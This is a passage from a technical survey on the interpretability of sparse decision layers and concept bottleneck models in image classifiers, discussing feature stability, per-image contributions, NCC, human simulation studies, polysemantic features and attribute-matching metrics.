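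When features are similar but not identical, how well the squared penalty prevents an arbitrary choice between them depends on α. At the same λ, the limit on the difference between their weights is 50 times looser with α = 0.99, the value Wong and colleagues used in their timing test, than with α = 0.5. The penalty may therefore be too weak at α = 0.99 to prevent an arbitrary choice. A smaller α would group similar features more reliably but give the reader more features to examine.

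The sparse layer uses the selected features, so an explanation of that layer can be correct even if the selection was arbitrary. But an arbitrary selection weakens any claim that these are the features that define the class.

### How stable is the selection?

Few studies seem to have directly measured whether sparse decision layers in image networks consistently select the same features. Hada and colleagues got similar results when they started their tree from five random settings, but they used the same trained VGG16 each time, so they did not test whether retraining the network would change the features or the tree.

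Studies of sparse autoencoders provide related evidence. *FaCT* compared dictionaries learned from the same layer of a DenseNet-121 with 8, 16 or 32 active entries per input. The stability scores were 0.76 for an earlier layer and 0.70 for a late one, so many concepts recurred across the dictionaries. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) trained five autoencoders on the same data from the image-text model SigLIP2, changing only the random seed. The highest-energy concepts matched almost perfectly across the five, but the low-energy ones were less consistent. Perhaps the strongest features of a decision layer are also more stable than the weaker ones, but both studies compare learned dictionaries, not the features that a solver selects for a class.

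A direct test would be to refit the sparse layer on several random samples of the training images, with the feature extractor frozen, and count how many of each class's selected features stay the same. Two random choices of 20 features from 2,048 would share only 0.2 features on average, so even modest overlap would be well above chance. The test should also record when a close duplicate replaces a feature, because that changes the explanation much less than a switch to an unrelated feature.

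## From class weights to contributions on a single image

Explaining a single prediction requires each feature's contribution to the score, which is the feature's value multiplied by its decision weight. The weights alone are not enough, because a large weight adds nothing when its feature is zero, and many small weights can together produce most of the score when their features are active.

### When the two rankings disagree

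Suppose a class has a weight of 3 on feature A, 1 on feature B and 0.1 on each of ten other features. On one image, A is inactive, B has the value 0.5 and the other ten each have the value 2.

| Feature | Weight | Share of weight | Value | Contribution | Share of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 1 | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Ten others together | 1 | 20% | 2 each | 2 | 80% |

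A and B hold 80% of the total weight but supply only 20% of the score. It takes nine contributions to cover 80% of the score.

Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, give figures for a real image, a photograph of an electric ray that their classifier labelled "stingray". These are three of the most important concepts:

| Concept | Value | Weight, stingray | Contribution, stingray | Weight, electric ray | Contribution, electric ray |
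|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or green dots | 5.87 | 0.30 | 1.77 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Blue dotted ray skin | 2.45 | 0.68 | 1.67 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Dotted ray skin | 1.30 | −0.72 | −0.93 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

For "stingray", the order by absolute weight is the reverse of the order by absolute contribution. The dots have the smallest absolute weight of the three but contribute the most, because their value is so high.

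Unlike the top-k weight share, contributions also stay the same when a feature is rescaled and its weight is adjusted to match.

### Counting contributions

De Santis and colleagues turned contributions into a measure of sparsity, the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For one image and one class, take the absolute value of every concept's contribution and sort these from largest to smallest as u_1, u_2 and so on up to u_K, where K is the number of concepts. Then

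NCC = average over images and classes of the smallest m for which u_1 + … + u_m ≥ τ × (u_1 + … + u_K)

NCC is the coverage number applied to contributions instead of weights. De Santis and colleagues set the level τ to 0.95, so an NCC of 5 means that, on average, five concepts account for at least 95% of the absolute contributions to a class score. A short explanation can leave out the small contributions that make up the rest. De Santis and colleagues also prove that NCC with τ = 1 equals NEC, the average number of nonzero weights per class, as long as no concept's value is exactly zero. That condition holds for their concepts but would fail for features that have passed through a ReLU.

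They prefer NCC because a low NEC can leave a varied class with too few concepts when there are few classes. NCC lets such a class keep weights on many concepts, as long as only a few of them contribute on each image. The effect was clearest on ISIC2018, a set of skin lesion images with seven classes. At an NEC of 5, their model used 29 concepts and was 69.4% accurate, while at an NCC of 5 it used 47 concepts and was 72.8% accurate. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, the same change raised accuracy only from 71.2% to 72.2%.

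Part of this gain comes from a looser limit, because NCC ignores the last 5% of the contributions. A model with an NCC of 5 therefore has an NEC of at least 5, and usually more. On ISIC2018, for example, using 47 concepts requires an average of at least 6.7 nonzero weights per class.

The average also covers every class, so on ImageNet only one in 1,000 of the counts concerns the predicted class. Explanations of predictions could therefore be longer than this average. De Santis and colleagues mention that one can compute NCC for the predicted class alone, which would be closer to what a reader of an explanation needs.

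### A model built from the network's own concepts

De Santis and colleagues used NCC to evaluate their Mechanistic Concept Bottleneck Model (M-CBM), which takes its concepts from a trained network. They build it in four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild the network's feature vectors. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, it expands 2,048 features into 8,192 entries, of which about 39 are active on an average image. Discard entries that are rarely or never active.
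2. Show the multimodal language model GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate an entry and ten that do not, and ask it to name the concept without using a class name. Merge entries with nearly identical names. On ImageNet, 2,648 concepts remain.
3. Have GPT-4.1 mark each concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images.
4. Train a new layer to predict these marks from the network's features, standardise its outputs, and fit a sparse decision layer to them with glm-saga.

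A name is only a guess about what an autoencoder entry responds to, so in the third step the model learns the named concept from labelled examples instead of using the entry itself.

On ImageNet, M-CBM was 72.18% accurate at an NCC of 5, compared with 62.20% for LF-CBM at the same NCC and 76.15% for the original ResNet-50. M-CBM's accuracy averaged 73.64% over six NCC settings from 5 to 30, so allowing much longer explanations recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost relative to ResNet-50.

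The result depends heavily on the annotations. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open-source model, ImageNet accuracy at the same NCC fell to 56.76%. The open-source model tended to give vaguer and more similar names, which left 1,768 concepts after merging. Even when NCC is low, the concepts may not mean what their names suggest, since models trained on random words can still do well.

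An explanation from M-CBM lists the largest contributions to the predicted class. For a wedding photograph that the model correctly labelled "bridegroom", the largest contribution is 4.07, from the concept "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet". Four other concepts, including formal attire and a men's suit jacket, add 5.41, and the remaining concepts add a net 0.26. The list is short and fairly easy to follow, and it shows that the classifier based its label largely on the presence of a bride.

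A person can also use such a list to test the model. In one skin image, M-CBM wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" and predicted a basal cell carcinoma. Setting that concept to zero changed the prediction to the correct class.

### When absent concepts contribute

Standardising gives a feature that is absent from an image a negative value, so a negative weight on that feature raises the score. The bias compensates for this shift, so features can contribute different amounts in the same classifier depending on where their zero point lies.

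The size of this effect depends on how common the feature is. Suppose a feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent. If it appears in 1% of images, standardising changes these values to about 10 and −0.1, so its absence hardly matters. If it appears in half of all images, they become 1 and −1, and absence counts as much as presence.

De Santis and colleagues label such contributions "NOT". Their example comes from a version of VLG-CBM for which they annotated every concept on images of all classes. This model correctly identified a great grey shrike, but its four largest contributions came from the absence of red shoulders, a stocky body, a large black spider and a small blue-green body. A person can easily read a list this short but learns very little from it about what the bird looks like. M-CBM's list for the same photograph starts with a black mask across the eyes, which accounts for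 more than half of the score.

### Few concepts per class, thousands per image

The predicted label is the class with the highest score, so a full account of a prediction includes the concepts behind every class's score. In *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) counted the concepts that models use. They call a concept active on an image if it has a nonzero value on that image and a nonzero weight for at least one class.

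| Model on ImageNet | Active concepts per image |
|---|---|
| LF-CBM | 4,238 |
| VLG-CBM, NEC of 5 | 3,019 |
| Their model without concept selection | 3,000 |
| Their model with concept selection | 42 |

Sparse weights barely reduce the total because different classes use different concepts. The concept values rarely reduce it either. In their own model, a concept's value is the cosine similarity between the image's features and the concept's direction, which is almost never exactly zero.

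The model selects concepts separately for each image. It subtracts a learned threshold from each similarity, keeps the k largest results and sets the others to zero. A sparse decision layer then uses the remaining concepts to score the classes. The researchers also switch off random concepts during training, because early versions relied too much on a single concept.

Accuracy seems to drop only slightly. The 2024 version of the work removed weak concepts with a ReLU, leaving an average of 21 of 3,000 active per ImageNet image. Its accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 79.6% without selection and 80.9% for the original network. On CUB, however, it still used 81 of 200 concepts per image. The ImageNet network was also the V2 version of ResNet-50. Norrenbrock and colleagues found that this version's features were unusually specific to single classes, which may have made selection easier.

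The count of active concepts has the same weakness as NEC, because a tiny effect on an unlikely class counts as much as a large effect on the predicted class. Someone who asks why the model chose "stingray" over "electric ray" needs only the concepts that affect those two scores. The larger count matters for claims about the whole decision, where "five concepts per class" can be very misleading.

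*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of concepts vary with the difficulty of the image. The method builds a list of concepts one at a time, each time adding the one that best reduces the remaining difference between the model and a conventional classifier on the same features. Training keeps a random number of concepts from the start of the list and zeroes the rest, so the model learns to predict from any number of them. On a new image, the model adds concepts in list order until its confidence reaches a chosen level.

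In their examples, two active concepts were enough to identify a gorilla with more than 90% confidence, and three were enough for a boxer. For an ice bear, the model needed five concepts to pass 50% and 14 to reach 95%. These are only three images, and the largest of their image datasets has 102 classes, but the examples suggest that a fixed target such as five may be more concepts than some predictions need and too few for others.

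### A long tail of small contributions

A list of top concepts can also be badly incomplete for a single class. *SIDE* (Dubovik, Struski and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with InfoDisent, an earlier method that replaces the last layer of a trained network. InfoDisent rotates the feature channels to separate different patterns. It treats each resulting channel as a "prototype" and explains the prototype with image patches that strongly activate it. InfoDisent's weights are never negative.

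On one ImageNet image, InfoDisent's top four prototypes supplied only 30% of the total class score of 12.89. The other 764 prototypes supplied the rest, contributing about 0.012 each on average. Of these, 17 had activations above 0.2 and 747 had activations below 0.2.

SIDE, the model that Dubovik and colleagues propose, removes most of this tail. It sets negative weights to zero during training, prunes all but the largest weights and then retrains those that remain. It used an average of 8.6 prototypes per prediction and was 82.6% accurate on ImageNet according to the paper's table, or 82.8% according to its text. InfoDisent reached 81.4% and the original network 83.4%.

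The figure of 8.6 counts the prototypes linked to classes with a probability above 50%, or to the top class if there are none. The image affects this count only by determining which classes are included, so the count is closer to NEC than to NCC. SIDE also replaces softmax with a sigmoid for each class, so each class's probability depends only on its own score. Adding the same weights to every class therefore no longer leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a class's own contributions are enough to explain its probability.

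### Contributions inside the network

In the last layer, a contribution is a simple product. A feature in an earlier layer affects the score through several nonlinear layers, so in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) estimated contributions with Integrated Gradients. This method moves from a baseline to the real input in small steps and adds up how much each unit changes the score along the way. They applied it to selected layers of ResNet-50 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the score of the top class.

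At every layer examined, contributions were sparser across channels than activations, as measured by the Hoyer index, and became sparser with depth. This supports the idea that only some of the active features matter to a given prediction. For example, a network may respond strongly to a background texture that has little effect on the winning class.

Sparser contributions can still be too numerous for a person to read. In a layer with 2,048 channels, a Hoyer index of 0.8 would correspond to about 97 equal contributions. Melander and colleagues also added the positive and negative effects within each channel before measuring sparsity. In early layers these effects were highly correlated, so a channel with large opposing effects could appear to contribute almost nothing. The correlation was weaker in later layers.

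They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions to find groups of channels that act together. For the class "black widow", removing the 2% of channels most prominent in two such groups greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on others. Across classes, groups based on contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than groups based on activations, which is good evidence that the estimated contributions reflect what the network uses.

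### When contributions cancel

NCC and similar measures add up absolute contributions, but the class score adds up signed ones. Let P be the sum of the positive contributions and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. Leaving aside the bias, the score is P − N, while the absolute total is P + N. A list that covers a fraction τ of the absolute total can therefore misstate the score by up to

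(1 − τ) × (P + N)

If P is 10 and N is 9, the score is 1 and the absolute total is 19. A list that covers 95% of the absolute total can still miss the score by 0.95, which is nearly the whole score. Percentages of the score itself are also a problem because they can exceed 100%. In the stingray example, the five largest contributions add up to 1.94, but the two positive ones among them add up to 3.44.

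Contributions can also cancel in the last line of an explanation. "All other concepts: 0.0" could mean that the other concepts contribute nothing, or that they contribute +2 and −2. Reporting the positive and negative sums separately would remove this ambiguity.

When a model's features and weights are non-negative, contributions cannot cancel within a class score, but they can still cancel in the difference between scores, which determines the label. The stingray score was 1.97 and the electric ray score was 1.65, a lead of 0.32. The two kinds of dots and spots at the top of the earlier table favoured "stingray" by 1.18 and 0.78, while "dotted ray skin" favoured "electric ray" by 1.56. This concept had the largest effect on the choice between the two classes, although it ranked third by contribution to "stingray".

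Even 95% coverage might not explain this choice. The absolute values of the five largest contributions to each class together add up to about 7.4, and 5% of that is 0.37, which is more than the lead.

*Do ResNets Route?* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides an extreme case of cancellation. A ResNet is made up of residual blocks, groups of layers that each add a correction to their input. Yan, Chen and colleagues switched these corrections on and off in every possible combination, which let them divide the network's output into the effects of single blocks and the extra effects of blocks acting together.

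Suppose a network with two blocks gives a score of 1 with both off, 5 with only the first on, 6 with only the second on, and 4 with both on. The separate effects are 4 and 5, and the joint effect is −6, since 1 + 4 + 5 − 6 = 4. Dropping the effect with the smallest magnitude, which is the first block's 4, would change the score from 4 to 0.

ResNet-18 has eight blocks and therefore 255 such terms, while ResNet-34 has 16 blocks and 65,535 terms. Yan and colleagues kept the largest terms for each image and compared the resulting prediction with the full network's.

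| Network | Terms kept | Share of squared size | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 25% | 93.6% | 30.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 50% | 99.7% | 87.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 25% | 88.1% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 50% | 97.9% | 0.6% |

Reconstructing the ResNet-34 output from half of its terms gave an error about 14 times as large as the true output. The terms are much larger than the output they add up to, so a small fraction of their total size is enough to change the prediction.

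These terms describe interactions between blocks, not features in the last layer, and the method of separating them produces alternating signs, which make cancellation more likely. Cancellation is probably much weaker in decision layers. In the stingray example, the absolute values of the five largest contributions added up to about 2.5 times their net sum. The decision weights and features are enough to calculate this ratio for each image. When it is high, a list with 95% coverage may still leave out what decided the label.

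## Whether people can understand the few features that remain

A short list of the features behind a decision helps only if the reader can tell what each one responds to. Wong and colleagues tested this with people, in probably the most direct study of a sparse decision layer. Later papers mostly use numerical measures of feature quality, which are easier to obtain but less informative about what a person understands.

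### Predicting the model from five features

Wong and colleagues asked whether people could simulate a classifier, which means predicting its output whether or not that output is correct. They hired annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each task had four steps:

1. The researchers picked one of 100 random ImageNet classes and did not tell the annotator which.
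2. They drew five random features from those that the decision layer used for this class, leaving out any with a weight below 5% of the largest.
3. They showed a synthesised image for each feature, with its importance on a scale from 0 to 100.
4. The annotator saw three photographs and chose the one that best matched the five patterns.

The correct answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability of the hidden class. According to the paper, it came from the top 0.01% of test images, ranked by that probability. Of the other two, one came from the 98th to 99th percentile and one from the 90th to 95th.

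The study included 1,000 tasks for the sparse layer and 1,000 for the dense one. Five annotators did each task for four cents apiece, and the researchers combined their answers in a vote weighted by each annotator's confidence.

| Correct choices | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 35.61% | 63.02% |
| Correct photograph shows the hidden class | 44.02% | 72.22% |
| Correct photograph shows another class | 30.64% | 57.33% |

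Random guessing would be correct 33.33% of the time. The margins of error are about 3 percentage points for all tasks combined and 4 to 5 points for the two subsets, so the sparse layer's advantage is far too large to be chance. The advantage also holds when the correct photograph shows a class other than the hidden one. An annotator who identified the hidden class as "quill" and looked for a quill would fail on those tasks, so people seem to have followed the model's patterns rather than just guessed the label.

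Still, the annotators were wrong more than a third of the time. Their score was about 45% of the way from guessing to a perfect result. A single annotator would probably do worse, because a vote among several people tends to cancel individual mistakes.

### What the comparison leaves open

The dense layer was unlikely to do well in this test because annotators saw only five features per class. If its weights followed the Gaussian or Laplace baseline, well over half of the 2,048 weights for a class would pass the 5% cutoff, and annotators would have seen five features out of more than a thousand. The sparse layer averaged 39 features per class, so five were about an eighth of the total.

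Both layers also take their features from the same network, so the result doesn't show that sparsity makes any single feature easier to understand. Annotators may have done better because they saw a larger share of the features the layer uses, or because the sparse layer selects more meaningful features. The study can't separate these explanations, although Wong and colleagues favour the second for "quill", where the sparse layer's features include a feather-like texture and a glass bottle.

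A fairer comparison would show the five heaviest features of each layer. The dense layer would probably still do worse, since in a similar robust network the dense layer's ten heaviest features were much less accurate on their own than the sparse layer's. But the gap might be much smaller.

The 63% figure may not carry over to an ordinary ResNet-50. According to the appendix, the study used an adversarially trained one, as did the feature visualisations in the main text. Wong and colleagues explain that visualisations of robust networks tend to look more like things people recognise than those of standard networks, which are often hard to make sense of. Robust networks are also less accurate, and the sparse layer in the study reached only 57.65% accuracy.

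The photographs were also fairly easy to tell apart. In a test set of 50,000 images, the two wrong answers would rank between 500th and 5,000th for the hidden class, which has only 50 images. Choosing between such photographs is much easier than predicting whether the model will label a dog a Rottweiler or a Doberman.

The accuracies in the table imply that only 37% to 38% of the correct photographs showed the hidden class. Most of them would probably have shown it if each was among the five highest-ranked of 50,000, so the sampling may have been looser than the paper describes.

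### Recognising single features

Wong and colleagues ran two more studies that come closer to testing individual features. One used a standard ResNet-50. From each layer, they chose 1,000 pairs of classes where the same feature had substantial weight for both classes. Annotators saw the class names and the three images from each class that activated the feature most strongly, and said whether all six images shared a pattern.

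Annotators found a common pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer than with the dense one. Since the features come from the same network, this is some evidence that sparse fitting picks features that people find easier to describe. The descriptions most often concerned colour and shape. Six pictures can share a pattern that has nothing to do with why the feature responded, so Wong and colleagues also tested some of the descriptions by adding the patterns, such as a chain-link fence or water, to new images from other classes. This consistently changed the sparse layer's prediction to the class linked with the pattern, such as "ballplayer" or "snorkel", though the paper gives no success rate.

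The other study looked at mistakes by the sparse layer on the robust network. Setting a single feature to zero restored the correct label in 26% of them. Annotators saw one of these misclassified images with visualisations of two features, and selected the ones that matched the image. They selected the feature behind the mistake 70.7% of the time and a random feature 16.6% of the time. People could therefore often see in the image what had misled the classifier, although they did not know the classifier's label or the correct one. This is good evidence that many features of the robust network correspond to something visible.

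### Preferring an explanation and predicting with it

In a later human study, reported in the appendix to the VLG-CBM paper, Srivastava and colleagues showed annotators an image with the top five concepts from VLG-CBM and the top five from an older concept bottleneck model, and asked which explanation was more reasonable. Annotators answered on a scale from 1 (the older model's was strongly better) to 5 (VLG-CBM's was strongly better), with 3 meaning a tie. For each comparison, three annotators rated each of 200 images.

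The average rating was 3.33 against LF-CBM and 3.38 against LM4CV, with a standard deviation of 1.54 in both cases. With 600 ratings per comparison, differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are only about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation.

The study also provides little evidence about sparsity itself, because the models differ in how they choose and detect concepts. Srivastava and colleagues limited the older models to five concepts per class and still found wrong or unhelpful explanations. One five-concept list from LaBo, another of the older models, includes "yellow head is thought to be a sign of maturity and wisdom".

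Asking people what seems reasonable is also a weaker test of understanding than asking them to predict what the classifier will do. They may prefer an explanation because it matches how they would recognise a bird themselves, even if the classifier works differently.

The evidence is weaker still for models with five learned features per class. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) states that measuring interpretability for people requires experiments with human subjects, and leaves these to future work. The later paper on QPM, by Norrenbrock and colleagues, instead shows mistakes that a reader could have predicted. The model separates Rottweilers from Dobermans only by the head, and sometimes confuses them when the head is hidden or at an awkward angle. It identifies black and tan coonhounds using the head features of both breeds, and can mistake either breed for a coonhound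 when little more than the head is visible.

These examples are encouraging because the explanation matches the behaviour, but the researchers knew the outcome when they selected them. A proper test would give people the explanation first and ask them to predict the errors.

### Features with several meanings

A feature is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. One cause is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has features. It does this by giving each property a direction that can involve several features. This works because most properties are absent from most images, so they rarely interfere.

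Suppose a network has two features and represents three properties by these directions:

- red eye: (1, 0)
- striped wing: (0, 1)
- hooked beak: (0.7, 0.7)

Feature 1 responds to both red eyes and hooked beaks. A class with the weights (1, 0) has the sparsest possible weights, but its score rises by 1 for a red eye and by 0.7 for a hooked beak.

In general, let x_i be the strength of property i in an image and v_i its direction. If the feature vector is the sum of x_i v_i over all properties, the class score without the bias is

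w · f = Σ x_i (w · v_i)

The class depends on every property for which w · v_i is not zero. A zero weight removes a feature, but it removes a property only if no remaining feature responds to that property. If a class uses five features and each has four meanings, a reader has to consider 20 possible reasons for a high score. This class would still count as depending on five things under both the top-k weight share and NEC.

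QPM's features can also have more than one meaning, as Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that the extra meanings persist through training because they usually do little harm. If a red-eye feature also responds to something unrelated in a picture of another bird, the red-eyed species gains only one of the five features in its score, so the model is unlikely to choose it. The mistake matters only if that species already has a high score.

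Researchers have proposed that QPM's features are "locally monosemantic", which means that a feature has one meaning among similar classes but several across the whole dataset. They tested this on the feature that separates the Bronzed Cowbird, which has a red eye, from the Shiny Cowbird. On images of these two species, the feature's value was higher when annotators had marked a red eye, and the difference was nearly four times its average value. Across all 200 species, the feature was less sensitive to red eyes because it also responded to other things.

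If this holds for other features and models, a short explanation could be reliable for a choice between two similar birds but misleading as a description of the feature. It would also explain why people can make sense of selected examples from models whose features have no single name. But the evidence comes from one feature of one model, and Norrenbrock and colleagues call it anecdotal.

### Separating the meanings with sparse autoencoders

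A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. If d_1, d_2 and so on are the directions in its dictionary, it rewrites each feature vector as

f ≈ z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + …

where only a few of the values z are nonzero on any image. With more entries than features, each property can have its own. In the example, a dictionary with the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7) would represent a hooked beak by one active entry instead of two half-active features.

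The dictionary does not automatically give a sparse explanation of the original decision layer. Substituting it into the class score gives entry i the weight w · d_i, which is rarely exactly zero, so a class with five nonzero weights over features could have thousands over dictionary entries. Still, only the entries active on an image can contribute to its score. To make the weights sparse as well, researchers have to fit a new decision layer, as De Santis and colleagues did, which produces a new classifier. The autoencoder also leaves an error, and no dictionary entry explains the part of the score that comes from it.

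Evidence from vision models in 2025 and 2026 is promising but mixed. De Santis and colleagues obtained concepts specific enough for people to understand and kept most of the original network's accuracy on ImageNet. However, both the concepts' names and the accuracy depended heavily on the language model they used.

Dictionary entries may also be unstable. The autoencoders trained on SigLIP2 matched each other better on their strongest entries than on their weaker ones, and when an entry appears in one dictionary but not in another, it is harder to argue that the network itself uses it. Even a stable entry can still be meaningless to people. A study like that of Wong and colleagues, with dictionary entries in place of features, would show whether splitting features helps people predict a classifier's output.

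### Features that detect a whole class

Some features have a single clear meaning and still explain nothing. A class detector responds to only one class, so using it to explain a prediction of that class is circular. In the extreme case, every class has its own detector and one nonzero weight, and the layer gets the best possible score on every measure of weight concentration.

PIP-Net, an earlier model, compares parts of an image with learned prototypes, or typical patterns. Its decision weights are sparse, with about 12 features per class on CUB, but the model has 731 features in total. These have about 2,400 connections to classes, so the average feature is used for only about three of the 200 species. Norrenbrock and colleagues found that some features had 99% of their total activation on a single class. They conclude that PIP-Net's sparse weights have no interpretable meaning, since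 the classes are "represented with themselves".

This is a strong objection to using PIP-Net's weights as a general account of its classes, but it is less decisive for single images. A feature that responds only to goldfinches may still respond to a particular part of the bird, and a person can see which part. However, the person doesn't learn which property of that part matters, or whether other species have it.

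Their remedy is to keep fewer features than classes. QPM uses 50 features and assigns five to each class, so the average feature is shared by 20 bird species on CUB, or 100 classes on ImageNet. The equal weights strengthen the effect, because raising a feature lifts the scores of all its classes by the same amount. This doesn't help distinguish between those classes, so training does little to make the feature respond to only one.

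The number of classes per feature matters mainly when the features are trained along with the layer. When Norrenbrock and colleagues fitted a sparse layer to frozen features on CUB, the layer used at most 1,000 weights across 809 features, so most features were used for only one class. These features were still nearly as general as those in the dense model, because fitting the layer did not change them.

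A feature shared by many classes does not necessarily have a single meaning. It might respond to a red eye that twenty species have in common, but it could also respond to several unrelated groups of species. Requiring classes to share features rules out a detector for one class, which may encourage polysemantic features.

### Measuring diversity, generality and contrastiveness

Norrenbrock and colleagues measured three properties of the features:

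- Diversity is high when a class's five heaviest features respond in different parts of the image. It ranges from 20%, when all five have the same map, to 100%.
- Generality, which they call Class-Independence, is the share of a feature's total activation that falls outside its strongest class. They subtract the feature's lowest value first.
- Contrastiveness is high when a feature is clearly either on or off. They fit two bell curves to its values and measure how little the curves overlap.

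A fourth measure, Structural Grounding, concerns classes. It takes the 25 pairs of bird species that are most alike according to CUB's attribute annotations, and compares the similarity of their decision weights with the similarity of their attributes. These are the results for CUB with a ResNet-50:

| Model | Diversity | Generality | Contrastiveness | Structural Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
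| Dense | 57.7% | 98.0% | 74.4% | 34.0% |
| glm-saga alone | 55.4% | 97.8% | 74.0% | 2.5% |
| PIP-Net | 99.1% | 75.6% | 99.5% | 6.7% |
| SLDD-Model | 88.2% | 96.2% | 87.2% | 29.2% |
| Q-SENN | 93.3% | 95.5% | 93.0% | 23.4% |
| QPM | 90.1% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 47.9% |

QPM does well on all four measures but leads only on Structural Grounding. PIP-Net has the highest diversity and contrastiveness, which is unsurprising because a class detector is usually either on or off. The dense network has the most general features, although *Take 5* describes the features of ordinary networks as mostly incomprehensible. The top scorer on each of the three feature measures is therefore a model that Norrenbrock and colleagues consider hard to interpret. They reasonably argue that a model needs to do well on all of them together, but even that would not rule out polysemantic features.

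On ImageNet, QPM's generality is 99.1% and its contrastiveness is 89.3%. Its diversity drops to 64.1%, well above the dense network's 37.1% but below Q-SENN's 82.0%.

The methods differ more in generality than is obvious from their scores. A feature that responded equally to all 200 species would score 99.5%, because its strongest class would have 0.5% of the activation. QPM's score of 97.0% means the strongest class has 3%, six times an equal share. For PIP-Net, the strongest class has 24%, nearly 50 times an equal share.

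A feature that singles out one species very clearly can also get a high generality score. Suppose a feature has the value 11 on one species and 1 on the other 199, except for one image where it is 0. The strongest class has 11/210 of the activation, or about 5%, so the generality is about 95%, which is close to Q-SENN's average.

The diversity score also depends on the formula. PIP-Net ranked last on an older version of the measure, with 20.5%, almost the worst possible score. Norrenbrock and colleagues replaced that version because it depended on the scale of the feature maps, and PIP-Net ranked first on the new one.

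Structural Grounding is easier to interpret for QPM because the similarity of two classes is the fraction of features they share. A score of 47.9% means the most similar species share a little over two of their five features on average. The clearest explanations come from pairs that share four, such as the two cowbirds, but *CHiQPM* reports that only 0.13% of pairs on CUB share that many, which would be about 26 of 19,900.

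ImageNet has no attribute annotations, so Norrenbrock and colleagues compared class names using CLIP, a model trained on images and text. QPM scored 34.5% on this measure, slightly below the SLDD-Model's 36.9%. However, the similarity of class names is a poor measure of how similar the classes look. CLIP's similarity score was higher for "hamster" and "snail" than for "Rottweiler" and "Doberman".

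### Matching features to bird attributes

Researchers can use CUB's 312 attributes to check more directly whether a feature matches something people have a name for. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock and colleagues compared each feature's average value on images with and without an attribute. In one SLDD-Model, some features matched colours and one matched a needle-shaped bill. The bill feature had a nonzero weight for all four species in which that attribute was common. Other features matched no attribute. They may have no clear meaning, or they may respond to something the annotators did not record.

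*Q-SENN* turns this comparison into a single score. For each feature, it takes the attribute with the largest difference and computes

(average when present − average when absent) / average over all images

after subtracting the feature's lowest value. The table gives the mean over all features on CUB. It also gives dependence, the average share of the absolute contributions to the predicted class that comes from the largest one. A high dependence can be a sign of class detectors.

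| Model | Attribute match | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.0 | 10.4% |
| glm-saga alone | 1.0 | 49.2% |
| SLDD-Model | 1.9 | 46.9% |
| Q-SENN | 2.2 | 30.0% |
| Q-SENN without equal-sized weights | 3.1 | 46.8% |
| Concept bottleneck model trained on attributes | 3.0 | 6.1% |

The SLDD-Model's features match the attributes almost twice as well as the dense network's, although Norrenbrock and colleagues did not use the attributes in training. The first two rows show that a sparse layer alone does not change the match. The match improves only in models whose features were trained to fit the layer.

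Oddly, though, one version of Q-SENN scores higher than a model trained to predict these attributes, so the score may be measuring something else. Suppose red eyes are present in 5% of images. A feature that is 1 on exactly those images and 0 elsewhere scores 1/0.05, or 20. Another feature is 1 only on a single species, which makes up 0.5% of the images and always has red eyes. Its average is 0.1 when red eyes are present, 0 when they are absent and 0.005 overall, so it also scores 20. The score therefore cannot distinguish a feature that detects red eyes from one that detects a single red-eyed species.

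Another result helps to rule out class detectors in Q-SENN. On CUB, the values of about 80% of its features fell into two separate clusters, "on" and "off". For each of these features, the "on" cluster contained more images than the largest class, so the feature must respond to more than one species. The dense network had far fewer two-cluster features, and for nearly all of them the "on" cluster contained no more images than the largest class.

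Norrenbrock and colleagues also tried to name Q-SENN's features automatically, by finding the attribute description whose CLIP similarity to the images rose and fell with the feature. They used human annotations to rank all 312 attributes by how well each matched the feature. On average, CLIP's choice ranked 43rd, compared with about 157th for a random choice, and between second and third among attributes of the same type, such as wing colours. The automatic names are much better than chance, but often wrong if taken literally.

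QPM has no comparable average. Norrenbrock and colleagues chose not to measure how well its individual features match human concepts, because polysemantic features are likely and hard to measure. A single score could mislead, since the red-eye feature, for example, would look like a poor match across all 200 species but an excellent one for the two cowbirds.

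## Sparse weights over features that mean nothing

Any classifier can have perfectly sparse decision weights. For example, we can treat the 1,000 ImageNet class scores of a dense ResNet-50 as new features and add a linear layer whose weight matrix is the identity, so that each class has a weight of 1 on its own score and 0 on every other. The new scores equal the old ones, so the predictions don't change, but each class now has one nonzero weight and a top-1 weight share of 100%.

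The construction also passes the other tests of concentration. Standardising the features changes the size of the 1s but not the zeros. Each feature's median weight across the classes is zero, so there is no common shift to subtract. Each class's one weighted feature is sufficient and necessary for that class, and it contributes the whole score on every image. Putting the features through a ReLU would add only one weight per class, because any score s equals ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s). Yet someone who asks why the network chose "goldfinch" learns only that the goldfinch score was the highest. The 2,048,000 weights that produce the scores are still in the previous layer.

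These features only detect classes, so they clearly don't explain the classifier's decisions. Class detectors are easier to mistake for an explanation when they have names like "yellow wing".

### Concepts that carry more than their names

Developers can train a concept bottleneck model's concept predictor and its decision layer together or one after the other. Either way, an explanation is reliable only to the extent that each predicted value measures the concept it is named after.

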